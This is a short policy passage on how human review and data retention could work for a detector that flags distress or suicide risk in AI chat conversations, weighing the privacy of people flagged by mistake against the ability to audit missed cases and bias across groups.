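Human review is easiest to justify just before a step that would do harm if the alarm were false, such as alerting a relative or calling the police. The reviewer could at first see only the messages that triggered the flag, and open more of the conversation if those were unclear. This would protect the privacy of people flagged by mistake, but a reviewer who saw only "I'm going to end it tonight" could miss an earlier message explaining that the user was leaving a job.

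Discarding distress signals also makes a detector harder to check. A company that keeps nothing can't find the people its detector missed or show that it works equally well for different groups. The company could ask some users for permission to study their conversations, as the makers of Ash did, and keep only total counts for everyone else. But the sample would leave out people who refuse, who may be the most private or the most afraid, so the measured error rates could be too low for them.
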